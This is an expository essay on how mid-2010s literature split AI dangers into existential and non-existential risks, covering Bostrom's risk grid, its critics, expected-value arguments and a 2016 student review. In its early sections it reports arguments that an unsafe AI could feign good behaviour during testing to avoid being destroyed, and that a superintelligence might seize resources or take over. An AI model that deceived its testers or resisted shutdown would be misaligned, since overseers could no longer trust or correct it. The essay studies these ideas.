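# Existential and non-existential risks of AI in the literature of the mid-2010s

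## Background: two literatures on the dangers of AI

The possible harms of artificial intelligence (AI) vary enormously in scale. A bank's software may unfairly refuse a mortgage, a self-driving car may kill a pedestrian, and some researchers think that a sufficiently capable AI could end human life altogether. Between about 2014 and 2017, writers who surveyed these dangers began to divide them into two categories. The first was existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second covered all other risks, from breaches of privacy to uncertainty about who pays when a robot injures someone.

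The distinction between existential and non-existential risks reflected two bodies of writing, with largely separate authors and favourite examples. Philosophers of computing, lawyers and roboticists wrote about machines that people were using or would soon use. A smaller group, most of them outside computer science departments, wrote about machines more intelligent than any person.

### Privacy, robots and liability

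The work on everyday harms begins with Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who helped develop electronic computers during the Second World War. In three books published between 1948 and 1963, he discussed unemployment, computer security, the duties of computer professionals and artificial intelligence. Many people at the time considered him eccentric, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*. The field had no name until 1976, when Walter Maner proposed "computer ethics" for the study of moral problems that computers aggravate, transform or create. He had noticed that the cases in a medical ethics course often became more complicated once computers were involved. Maner also wrote a teaching kit that covered privacy, computer crime, decisions by computer and professional codes.

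Maner's colleague Deborah Johnson doubted that computers create wholly new moral problems, though she granted that they transform old ones in important ways. Other philosophers joined the debate over the following years, and a version of it returns whenever someone claims that advanced AI is a different kind of problem from earlier machines.

Scholars often date the field proper from 1985, as Brey notes in *Computer Ethics* (2009), because Johnson and the philosopher James Moor published founding texts that year. Its agenda stayed close to working life. The example topics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Ethics* (2006) include the workplace, computer crime, privacy, intellectual property and professional responsibility, but not human extinction.

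Robots raised further concerns. In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) examined robots that manufacturers were developing to look after children. They asked how such robots affect children's privacy, whether they should be allowed to physically restrain a child, whether they deceive children, and who is responsible for what they do. They worried most about the effect on children's emotional wellbeing. Robots that care for old people prompted similar worries about the loss of human contact and liberty. Campaigners pressed for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Lawyers took up liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm. If a self-driving car hits someone, for example, the owner, the manufacturer or the programmer might be liable.

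Machine ethics, a neighbouring project with a more ambitious aim, is the attempt to build moral reasoning into machines themselves. For example, a care robot might have to weigh a patient's refusal of medicine against the danger of a missed dose. Mitchell Waldrop introduced the term in *AI Magazine* in 1987, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, and a symposium in 2005 defined the field. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published a book on it, *Moral Machines*, in 2008.

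### From Good's argument to the institutes

The literature on superhuman machines started from hope. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, written in 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) wrote that human survival depends on the early building of an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon lie far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, it is the origin of what later writers called the singularity. Good added that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need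 ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers turned that condition into a research problem.

For decades the idea appeared mostly in essays and fiction, but organizations began to form around it in 2000. In July of that year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, and two others founded the Singularity Institute, which later moved to Berkeley and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its founders first meant to build a self-improving AI with good intentions, but by the time they renamed it in 2013, the aim was to reduce the risk from AI that lacked such intentions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed a counterpart at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005. Timelines Wiki describes the AI safety work of those years as close to transhumanism, the movement that hopes to transform human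 beings through technology. That association probably did not help the work's reception among computer scientists.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gives the clearest version of these researchers' argument. An AI could endanger people without hating them, because human survival requires scarce resources, energy above all, and an AI with almost any goal could find another use for those resources. If a superintelligent AI could harvest all the available energy, and its goal did not include supporting human life, people would probably not survive. Testing might not reveal the danger, since an unsafe AI could behave well until it was too powerful to stop, knowing that its makers would otherwise destroy it.

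How fast this might happen depends on how much each improvement helps an AI find others, and on how quickly the easy ones run out. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected the first effect to be stronger and progress to accelerate. They thought software was the bottleneck, so by the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies. As a remedy, they proposed "Friendly AI", a system whose benevolent motives stay stable while it rewrites its own code.

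The argument is conditional at nearly every step, and the paper is fairly open about this. It offers no method for building an AI with human-level intelligence and expresses little confidence that anyone would build one within a few decades. It bases the case for acting early on this uncertainty combined with the size of the stakes. It also reports no experiments, so a computer scientist who doubted the speed of an intelligence explosion had little to check.

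### Both literatures in one chapter

Bostrom and Yudkowsky knew the work on everyday harms and discussed both sets of problems in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter that appeared in print in June 2014, according to MIRI's *New chapter in Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). In their opening example, a bank uses a machine learning program, which finds its own rules in past data, to recommend which mortgage applicants to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that the program is not given applicants' race, yet its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. The program may be using addresses, which can stand in for race. An auditor can discover this if the program uses a simple decision tree, but doing so may be nearly impossible if it uses a complicated neural network. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that a program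 which takes over a social function should be open to inspection, predictable to the people it governs and hard to manipulate, and that some identifiable person should answer for its failures.

The mortgage program is domain-specific AI, often called narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task. Their other example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but could not play checkers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual task. Nobody had built one in 2014, but the term describes the kind of single system that could learn chess, drive a car and make a scientific discovery. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every intellectual task, and Good's ultraintelligent machine is the standard example.

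Bostrom and Yudkowsky held that the move from narrow to general AI changes the engineering problem. The designer of a nuclear reactor lists the things that can go wrong inside it and makes each one harmless. This method was already hard to apply to Deep Blue, because its programmers could not predict its moves. If they had chosen the moves themselves, it would have played no better than they did. They could be confident only that its moves would tend towards a win. An AGI would act across thousands of situations nobody has foreseen, so engineers could not list everything that might go wrong and would have to verify what the system is trying to do.

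The chapter also moves from harms to individuals, such as the unjust refusal of a mortgage, to human extinction, where it uses the definition of existential risk that Bostrom published in 2002. Severity rises with capability in this scheme, although the two are separate, since a narrow system in charge of weapons could kill a great many people. In the conclusion, Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that current AI raises few ethical issues not already present in the design of cars or power plants. This is hard to reconcile with the chapter's opening, because cars and power plants don't reject loan applicants based on where they live.

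### 2014 and 2015

Commercial success gave both groups of writers a larger audience. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, had begun to work on image and speech recognition, where progress had long been slow. As a result, effects on society that had seemed far away "suddenly seem pressing", according to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post from CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge. In January 2014 Google announced that it had bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general AI, and set up an AI ethics board at the same time.

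That summer Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued at length that a superintelligent AI could have arbitrarily bad consequences and that work on the problem should start well in advance. Celebrities also warned about AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, had already written *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* for The Independent in May. They placed autonomous weapons in the near term, economic upheaval in the medium term and loss of control further off. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether it can be controlled at all. In August the entrepreneur Elon Musk speculated on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, as reported in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk: Artificial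 Intelligence Is Humanity's 'Biggest Existential Threat'*. In an October talk at MIT, which Kedmey covered in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014), Musk called AI possibly humanity's "biggest existential threat".

These warnings mattered more as publicity than as evidence. Russell was the only AI researcher among the people who issued them, and they were not independent of the new institutes. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted when their article appeared. Musk soon gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped found in 2014, announced the gift in its *January 2015 newsletter* (2015).

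Everyday harms also drew publicity at about the same time, including real cases similar to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's imaginary mortgage program. In 2015 Google apologised after its photo app labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that a program that scored American defendants' risk of reoffending wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones.

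The two groups met at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme. The law professor Ryan Calo gave the first overview talk, on AI and the law, and Russell spoke the same morning on the long-term future of AI. The intelligence explosion and the law also had separate sessions. On Sunday afternoon, Bostrom and Musk were among the speakers on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and Yudkowsky was on the panel. Monday morning's session covered law and ethics, including military systems and liability. To illustrate the liability problem, the organisers wrote that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 deaths on American roads each year, carmakers could expect 16,000 lawsuits and no thanks for the lives saved. Moor and Wallach, from computer ethics and machine ethics,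 also attended.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed about a week later. It recommended research to make AI systems do "what we want them to do", drawing on fields from economics and law to computer security, and an attached document gave examples. The letter does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". Tegmark circulated it to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people, such as the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who thought that alarming press coverage was giving their field a bad name. The wording was broad enough that Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed, as did Etzioni and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Calo also signed, and had given substantial input to the attached priorities, according to the University of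 Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015).

### Names without camps

In 2026, "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are the names of two research communities. AI ethics mainly studies the moral, legal and social effects of AI systems in use. Auditing a mortgage program for racial bias is typical work. AI safety studies how to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing unintended harm. A typical problem is how to design an AI that keeps its goals when it modifies itself.

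In 2014 the terms "AI ethics" and "AI safety" did not divide people so neatly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky used "AI ethics" for the problems of AGI, and they wrote that building an AI that becomes more ethical than its makers was perhaps the ultimate challenge of "machine ethics". "AI safety" was already in use, and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) applied it to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), a news report on the same letter, described the signatories as calling for attention to "safety and ethics" together. Even a year later, the philosopher Vincent Müller's collection *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) included both a paper on the limits of machine ethics and one on ending existential risk.

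Researchers who wanted to survey the dangers of AI in these years therefore had to decide for themselves how to divide them, since they could not copy a boundary between two established fields. What rule did they use, and how did it affect later work?

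## The test that separated existential risks from all others

The test came from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper about disasters of every kind, including badly programmed AI, asteroids and nuclear war. Bostrom described the size of a risk along three dimensions. Scope is the number of people at risk, intensity is how badly the outcome would affect each of them, and probability is the best current estimate of how likely the outcome is.

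Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity has two levels. People can recover from an endurable outcome, or at least find ways to cope with it. A terminal outcome kills them or harms them so severely and irreversibly that they can no longer hope for the kind of life they want. Permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison are both terminal in this sense. Scope and intensity together make a grid of six cells. Bostrom put an example in every cell but the last, which he marked with an X:

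| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |

The X stands for risks where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The other five cells have no collective definition. A risk is non-existential if it falls short on scope, intensity or both, which puts a stolen car and a genocide in the same category. Bostrom did not think them alike, and he wrote that an endurable risk can still be horrible. But later writers adopted only the definition of the sixth cell, as a 2016 literature review of AI risks did, which left "non-existential" to mean every other risk.

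Probability does not decide which cell of the grid a risk belongs in. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counted it as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could rule it out at the time. Calling AI an existential risk therefore describes how bad the outcome would be, not how likely it is. Bostrom addressed likelihood separately, and he thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster from all causes below 25%.

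Bostrom had a practical reason for giving these risks their own category. People learned to live with car accidents, epidemics and volcanoes by trial and error, but that method fails for a disaster that leaves no one to apply the lesson. This argument is less controversial than the one his work on the subject is best known for, because it does not depend on how many people might live in the future.

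Bostrom revised both his grid of risks and his definition of existential risk in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He renamed the "terminal" column "crushing" and added a column for imperceptible harms, such as the loss of one hair. He also added two rows, for harms that last for many generations and for nearly all future ones, which left existential risk as one cell in fifteen. The definition now included the "premature" extinction of humanity and the loss of its potential for "desirable" development. Under this definition, it would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity died out after achieving most of what it could.

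The 2013 paper also divides existential risks into four classes. In the first, humanity goes extinct too early. In the second, it survives but stagnates permanently, well below the highest level of technology it could reach. In the third, it reaches that level, but in a badly and irreversibly flawed way. In the fourth, it reaches that level without such flaws but later ruins its prospects. Bostrom acknowledged that the last two require a judgement about what is valuable.

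### Four AI cases

Suppose Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage program wrongly rejects one applicant. The harm is personal and endurable, like the theft of a car. If the program rejects thousands of black applicants across a city, the scope becomes local, but the harm is still endurable by this test.

A trading program error that costs a firm $440 million belongs in the same local, endurable cell as a national recession that might cost thousands of times as much. The firm may not survive, but the grid classifies risks by their harm to people, and the firm's staff and investors can recover.

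A regional war fought with autonomous weapons is harder to classify. It would be terminal for the people it killed, and perhaps for a persecuted group, but humanity would recover. Bostrom said the same of a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, and he classed even a conventional world war as endurable. But the regional war might escalate into an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States, which he counted as an existential risk because nobody can be sure that civilisation would recover. The same weapon system can therefore pose both existential and non-existential risks, depending on the outcome considered.

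In the last case, a world government uses AI to watch everyone so closely that no opposition can ever form. This is an existential risk even if nobody dies, because the regime is permanent. Bostrom's 2002 list includes a misguided world government that uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt, and he cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an example. By Bostrom's test, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be endurable, however many people it murdered, but Huxley's comfortable dictatorship would not be. The same paper also includes surveillance among the technologies that Bostrom wanted to promote, because it could help governments enforce bans on dangerous inventions.

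AI appears in several other parts of Bostrom's scheme. A superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem might turn the solar system into a giant calculator, killing everyone in the process. A small group controlling the first superintelligence might permanently impose its own values on the world. The 2013 paper adds a future in which machines replace people and build a rich civilisation but have no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys it.

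### Disputes over the line

The treatment of genocide drew the angriest criticism. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls the threshold callous and too high to be useful, since it excludes every atrocity in recorded history. Bostrom had invited this criticism by describing the worst disasters of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The chapter also argues that genocide meets his definition, because its perpetrators try to eliminate some ways of being human forever. On Bostrom's grid, however, the destruction of a people is already terminal, and only its scope keeps it from counting as an existential risk. The dispute is about whether humanity has a single potential, which survives the loss of one people, or whether each people's future matters in its own right.

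Other critics accepted the aim but questioned the wording. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, observed that CSER's website defined an existential risk as a threat to the existence of the entire human species. That definition excludes the permanent surveillance state, and it would count people slowly evolving into a wiser and kinder species as a catastrophe, since *Homo sapiens* would be gone. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, likewise finds that extinction is a useful concept but does not cover all the cases of interest.

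Bostrom's definition has the opposite problem. Torres imagined engineers copying the mind of a religious extremist into a computer, where it multiplies into a population of superintelligent beings that kill all humans, settle the galaxy and flourish. Taken literally, the 2002 definition does not count this as an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life from Earth has survived and fulfilled its potential. Torres thought this plainly wrong, and noted that Bostrom himself treated such a takeover as an existential risk. The problem is central to AI, where people worry most about being replaced by machines that carry on without them. Torres suggested defining the victims as the present population or any future population "that we care about". This gives the right answer in both examples, but people who care about different futures will disagree about which outcomes are existential catastrophes.

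The word "potential" raises the same difficulty. To a transhumanist, it means ever greater technology and perhaps a new kind of being. Someone who wants humanity to go back to hunting and gathering would consider that a disaster, and as Torres pointed out, no fact can settle the disagreement.

A few weeks later, *A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015) criticized the grid itself. A version from 2008 had added a "transgenerational" row above the personal, local and global ones. Those three describe how far a harm spreads in space, but the new row describes how long it lasts. A survivable mutation in one person's egg or sperm cells affects that person now and their descendants indefinitely, so it is both personal and transgenerational, and the grid has no cell for it. The 2013 version, which has two rows for duration, has the same fault. A surveillance state that rules a single country forever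 does not fit in the grid either, because it is permanent but local.

Torres proposed measuring a risk's intensity, reach in space and reach in time separately. Existential risks would then be worldwide and permanent, and either fatal to the whole population or extremely damaging to it. This change barely affects which risks count as existential. It is more useful for non-existential risks, because it separates a harm that passes within a few years from one that still affects a community's grandchildren.

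### Why a category is not a ranking

People tend to read a grid of risks as a list of priorities. Risk managers design risk matrices to be read this way, combining ratings for frequency and severity in a table that gives each hazard a priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox analyzed these tables mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

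Suppose, for example, that a risk matrix divides probability at 50% and losses at $50 million. A hazard with a 45% chance of costing $45 million falls in the lowest cell, although its expected loss is about $20 million. A hazard with a 5% chance of costing $55 million gets a higher rating for severity, but its expected loss is under $3 million. Such errors are most common where severe events are rare and mild ones frequent. Cox found that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random in that situation. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the result, notes that this pattern is quite common in practice.

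AI risks follow the pattern too, since wrongful loan refusals are frequent and human extinction has not happened. Neither axis of Bostrom's grid measures frequency, so it is not a risk matrix in Cox's sense, and Bostrom claimed only that existential risks are more serious than others *of the same probability*. But people actually have to compare a near-certain small harm with an uncertain enormous one, and the grid can't settle that comparison. It requires estimating the probability of each harm and multiplying it by the harm's severity.

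### The arithmetic of future lives

Bostrom began his 2013 calculation with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second would prevent all future human history.

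To put a number on that history, suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. This gives 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that some project reduces the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one in 100 million:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

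The project is therefore worth 100 million lives, a hundred times as much as saving a million people for certain. If space settlement and minds that run on computers are possible, Bostrom's estimate rises to 10⁵² lives, and he gave that figure a 1% chance of being right. He wrote that cutting the risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, but his own figures give a result ten billion times larger.

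The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* quotes an earlier version of the argument, which holds that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. If the future lasts at least a billion years, 1% of it is at least 10 million years.

Bostrom derived a rule of thumb from this, "maxipok", which was to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe, when acting for the good of humanity as a whole. The sixth cell thus became a priority for anyone who accepted the argument. The other cells could still be relevant. Bostrom wrote that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk, good or bad, than through the lives themselves. He did not work out how ordinary harms might add up to an existential catastrophe,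 a possibility that later writers called accumulative existential risk.

The calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value and that this value adds up, so that two similar lives count for twice as much as one. It also assumes that a life counts equally whenever it is lived and whether or not the person already exists. Bostrom presented these assumptions as simplifications. The calculation also ranks actions by expected value, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, however small. It credits the project with the entire billion years, which assumes that nothing else could cut them short.

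### Objections and replies

The result depends heavily on that last assumption. In the podcast interview *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticises calculations of this kind for ignoring background risk, the danger that remains after a particular catastrophe has been averted. Bostrom reported that estimates of 10% to 20% for existential risk this century were fairly typical. If the risk stayed at 10% in every century, humanity could expect to last only about ten more centuries, or 10 billion lives at a billion per century. The same project would then be worth about 100 lives instead of 100 million.

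The usual reply is that the risk is unusually high now and will later fall. Bostrom gave reasons to expect this once humanity has mastered its technology. A disaster on one planet could not destroy a civilisation with many self-sustaining space colonies, there would be fewer dangerous inventions left to discover, and superintelligent advisers could foresee trouble. These points are reasonable, but they rely on the space travel and machine intelligence that the estimate of 10¹⁶ lives was supposed to leave out, so the estimate is less conservative than it looks.

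Even if the future is as large as Bostrom thought, many people doubt that a tiny chance of affecting it should outweigh a certain good. A person who follows expected value without limit must accept any sacrifice for a minute probability of a large enough benefit, which philosophers call fanaticism. Capping how valuable a future can be would avoid this, but *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that the best action today would then depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared, which seems absurd. Bostrom conceded in a note that very small chances pose unresolved problems. He argued that the total risk is not small, citing an informal poll, mostly of academics, whose median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. That estimate supports taking the danger seriously, but the problem remains for an individual donor or researcher, whose own effect on a 19% risk may still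 be minute.

Tractability, or whether anyone can reduce the risk, is a separate problem. No experiment could detect a change of one in 100 million in the probability of human extinction, and a project meant to reduce the risk might increase it. Bostrom warned that officials could use speculative fears to justify aggression or oppressive security agencies. He also observed that when an analysis finds a disaster extremely unlikely, the chance of a mistake in the analysis can be larger than the probability it reports. The same must be true of an analysis that finds a project would reduce the risk by a tiny amount.

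In reply, Bostrom could point to some measures whose effects are easier to judge, such as tracking asteroids and storing reserves. For the larger dangers, he thought the best investment might be research into the risks and possible remedies. He compared an unknown danger to a cave that may contain a hungry lion. A person has reason to stay out even without knowing the exact probability that the lion is there. This is good advice if avoiding the cave is easy, but it is less helpful to a government that must choose between AI safety research and enforcing laws against discrimination.

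The moral objection is that people who may never exist have no claim on those who do. Someone who counts only the roughly seven billion people alive in 2013 would value the same one-in-100-million reduction in risk at about 70 lives. That would still be well worth a modest price, but it would no longer outweigh every other cause.

Bostrom answered that many other moral views also condemn existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams, for instance, described the future of humanity as a shared project that deserves loyalty. People may also have a duty to pass on what they inherited, and most have strong preferences about what happens after their death. In an online discussion, Nick Beckstead replied that the argument needs no assumption about the value of creating extra people. For example, Bostrom suggested that mature technology could give software minds lives of unlimited length,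 so the loss might be enormous even if the number of people did not grow. Still, Bostrom admitted that moral theories differ over how much priority existential risk deserves. Extinction would be terrible under all of them, but the figure of 100 million lives comes only from the theory that adds up possible people.

### Whether futures come in two kinds

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) agreed that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important. He denied that this singles out existential risk, since many actions besides reducing existential risk might also affect that potential.

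*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A world government could reduce that chance to zero, but it would make society permanently more authoritarian and the whole future 5% less valuable. The expected value of the future is therefore 99% of its full value without the government and 95% with it. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's test, even though it affects everyone for ever and outweighs the extinction risk that the government removes.

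The rule works well only if likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless, with little in between. Bostrom had similarly written that the concept would be less useful if many scenarios were about equally plausible and varied continuously in how good they were. He thought many reasonably good civilisations might approach the best possible one over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a dictator who never died could learn what is right and not care, or groups with different values could divide space between them, some using their share well and others badly.

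Readers of *Against Maxipok*, an online summary of the paper, defended the rule on practical grounds. One argued that a rule of thumb cannot be false, only more or less helpful than the alternatives, and that the paper had attacked a stronger principle than Bostrom's. Another thought that China, Russia and the United States might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

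## A 2016 literature review built on the two categories

A writer can also use Bostrom's test to sort a long list of worries about AI without taking a side in these disputes. Meek, Barham and colleagues (2016) did this in *Managing the Ethical and Risk Implications of Rapid Advances in Artificial Intelligence*, a twelve-page literature review for a conference on engineering management. One section covers "Existential AI Risks" and the next covers "Non-Existential AI Risks". The paper grew from a class project at Portland State University in the autumn of 2015. Although the students did not invent the division, their paper is a useful example of how people applied it, because readers can compare its table of issues with the test.

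### What the students read

They wrote for managers and policymakers, who they thought had little practical guidance on AI. Their 61 references include dictionaries, blog posts, histories of computing and a textbook on managing innovation. For the risks themselves, they relied mostly on four works, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, called research on AGI unethical and wanted to restrict it. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, used equations to describe how future machines would behave and discussed who would own them. Sharkey (2008), in *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics*, wrote about robots that look after children, feed old people or fight wars. Of the four, only Sharkey dealt mainly with machines that existed or that engineers were already developing.

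Meek and colleagues classified theories first and then risks. The main disagreement they found was over how to make an AI behave well. One approach, machine ethics, would give it the ability to reason morally. Yampolskiy objected that people do not agree on a moral code, and that a machine as ethical as a human would still sometimes do wrong. He proposed "safety engineering" instead, which would confine a powerful AI, learn from experiments on limited systems, and aim for machines that can prove they are safe. The review also covered robot rights, the law on autonomous machines, and whether a technology can be intrinsically good or evil.

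The students took the distinction between a moral agent, which acts, and a moral patient, which the action affects, from a 2004 paper by Luciano Floridi and J. Sanders. Machine ethics and safety engineering protect human patients from AI agents, while robot rights protect AI patients from human agents. Surveillance is hard to classify this way because some people use AI as a tool against others. Job losses are also hard to classify because the students could not tell whether people would hand over their work willingly or machines would take it by force.

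### From six cells to two

The students considered a finer classification of risks and rejected it. They described Bostrom's grid but swapped the words "scope" and "intensity" and cited Yampolskiy's paper, which does not contain the grid. They also mentioned Torres's proposal to measure reach in space and in time separately. They then cited Cox on the difficulty of comparing very different risks without good data, and decided to distinguish only between existential and non-existential risks.

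This is a strange lesson to draw from Cox, who complained that a table with few cells gives very different hazards the same rating. Cutting six cells to two makes that problem worse. The decision did spare the students from inventing ratings without data, which was sensible for a class project. But a two-way split still requires applying the test to each item, which Meek and colleagues did not do systematically in either of their risk sections.

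They added two further divisions. One separates domain-specific AI from AGI, which they treated as another name for superintelligence. The other separates effects on humans and other living beings from issues that concern the AI itself. Their table contains these entries:

| | Effects on living beings: existential risks | Effects on living beings: non-existential risks | AI technology itself |
|---|---|---|---|
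| Domain-specific AI | Unethical decision-making | Privacy; human dignity and respect; transparency of decisions; safety; obeying the law; inequality of wealth; manipulation of society | AI jurisprudence; liability and negligence; unauthorized manipulation of AI |
| AGI | Direct competition with humans; unpredictable outcomes | Competing for jobs; property and legal rights | AI death; immoral decisions of the kind people make; safety mechanisms for self-improving systems; the rights and duties of an AI |

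Three two-way divisions should produce eight cells, but the table has six because the students did not divide the last column by severity. Issues in that column therefore have no severity rating. One of them is "Safety mechanisms for self-improving systems," which Yampolskiy called the grand challenge of the field because a safe machine might design an unsafe successor, and a single bug could cancel every guarantee after thousands of generations of redesign. He hoped each generation could produce a proof of its own safety for people to check. If this research fails, the result could be the extinction he feared, yet the table does not connect it with existential risk.

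### Weapons and jobs

Meek and colleagues discussed killing in war under both categories. In the existential section, their example of unethical decision-making is an AI that operates war machinery for its country and must decide whether to end human lives. The non-existential section discusses vehicles that target and kill people without direct human control. These could easily be the same machine, but the suggested remedies differ. Meek and colleagues wrote in the existential section that countries might have to outlaw such technologies altogether, while in the non-existential section they hoped that existing law would solve some of the problems. There they cited a Geneva Convention of 1944. The correct year is 1949, and Sharkey's article contains the same mistake.

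Neither passage describes an existential risk by Bostrom's test, because neither explains how the killing could end or permanently cripple humanity. Sharkey was worried that robots would fail to distinguish civilians from combatants. A program needs a clear definition of a civilian, and the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions defines one only as someone who is not a combatant. Even with a better definition, Sharkey thought, a robot's sensors could not tell the two apart at close quarters. Military planners wanted autonomy anyway, so that one soldier could launch a large-scale robot attack.

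Hibbard described a danger from military AI that comes closer to the definition. Rulers have always needed obedient soldiers, and an army of robots would remove that limit, so a small group could rule humanity by force. Hibbard considered this a greater long-run risk than inaccurate robot weapons. A regime that no uprising could remove might be permanent, like the surveillance state in Bostrom's list. The students cited Hibbard's book several times but left this risk out.

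The table also contradicts the text on narrow AI. The students reported Yampolskiy's view that domain-specific systems, such as spellcheckers and mail sorters, pose no existential risk and are therefore ethical, but their table lists unethical decision-making as an existential risk of domain-specific AI. The table is probably closer to the truth. Spellcheckers don't represent all narrow systems, and a program that controls nuclear weapons could contribute to a catastrophe even if it could do nothing else.

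Competition for work also appears in both categories. Yampolskiy had argued that AGI could beat people in every domain, which would make humankind unnecessary and so subject to extinction. In the students' version, human workers become more expensive or less effective than machines, resulting in "redundancies (or extinction) of the human labor force", which is different from the extinction of the species. Hibbard thought ordinary people would most likely be unable to compete but would live in comfort, because the most intelligent minds would be compassionate enough to provide for them.

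The table lists "direct competition with humans" as existential and "competing for jobs" as non-existential, both in the AGI row. The distinction between people losing their work and losing control of their future is real, but the passage on direct competition is mostly about employment, so it does not show where one becomes the other. The students also made the distinction harder to draw by merging AGI with superintelligence. The table has a single row for machines with a person's abilities, which might take jobs, and machines with far greater abilities, which might take over the world.

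Their best case for an existential risk in this area is gradual dependence. People might let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decide better, until people no longer have a choice. The students wrote that this "has been proposed". It matches a long passage that Yampolskiy quoted from the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, who predicted that switching the machines off would eventually amount to suicide. A permanent loss of control fits Bostrom's definition much better than unemployment does, although Kaczynski is an awkward source to cite for it.

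### Dead machines and unpredictable ones

The text lists "Death of AI" as one of four existential risks. The students imagined a laboratory that deletes an AI because it performs badly, or loses one because the research money runs out, and asked whether deletion is murder. The table, however, lists AI death in the column for AI itself and not as an existential risk.

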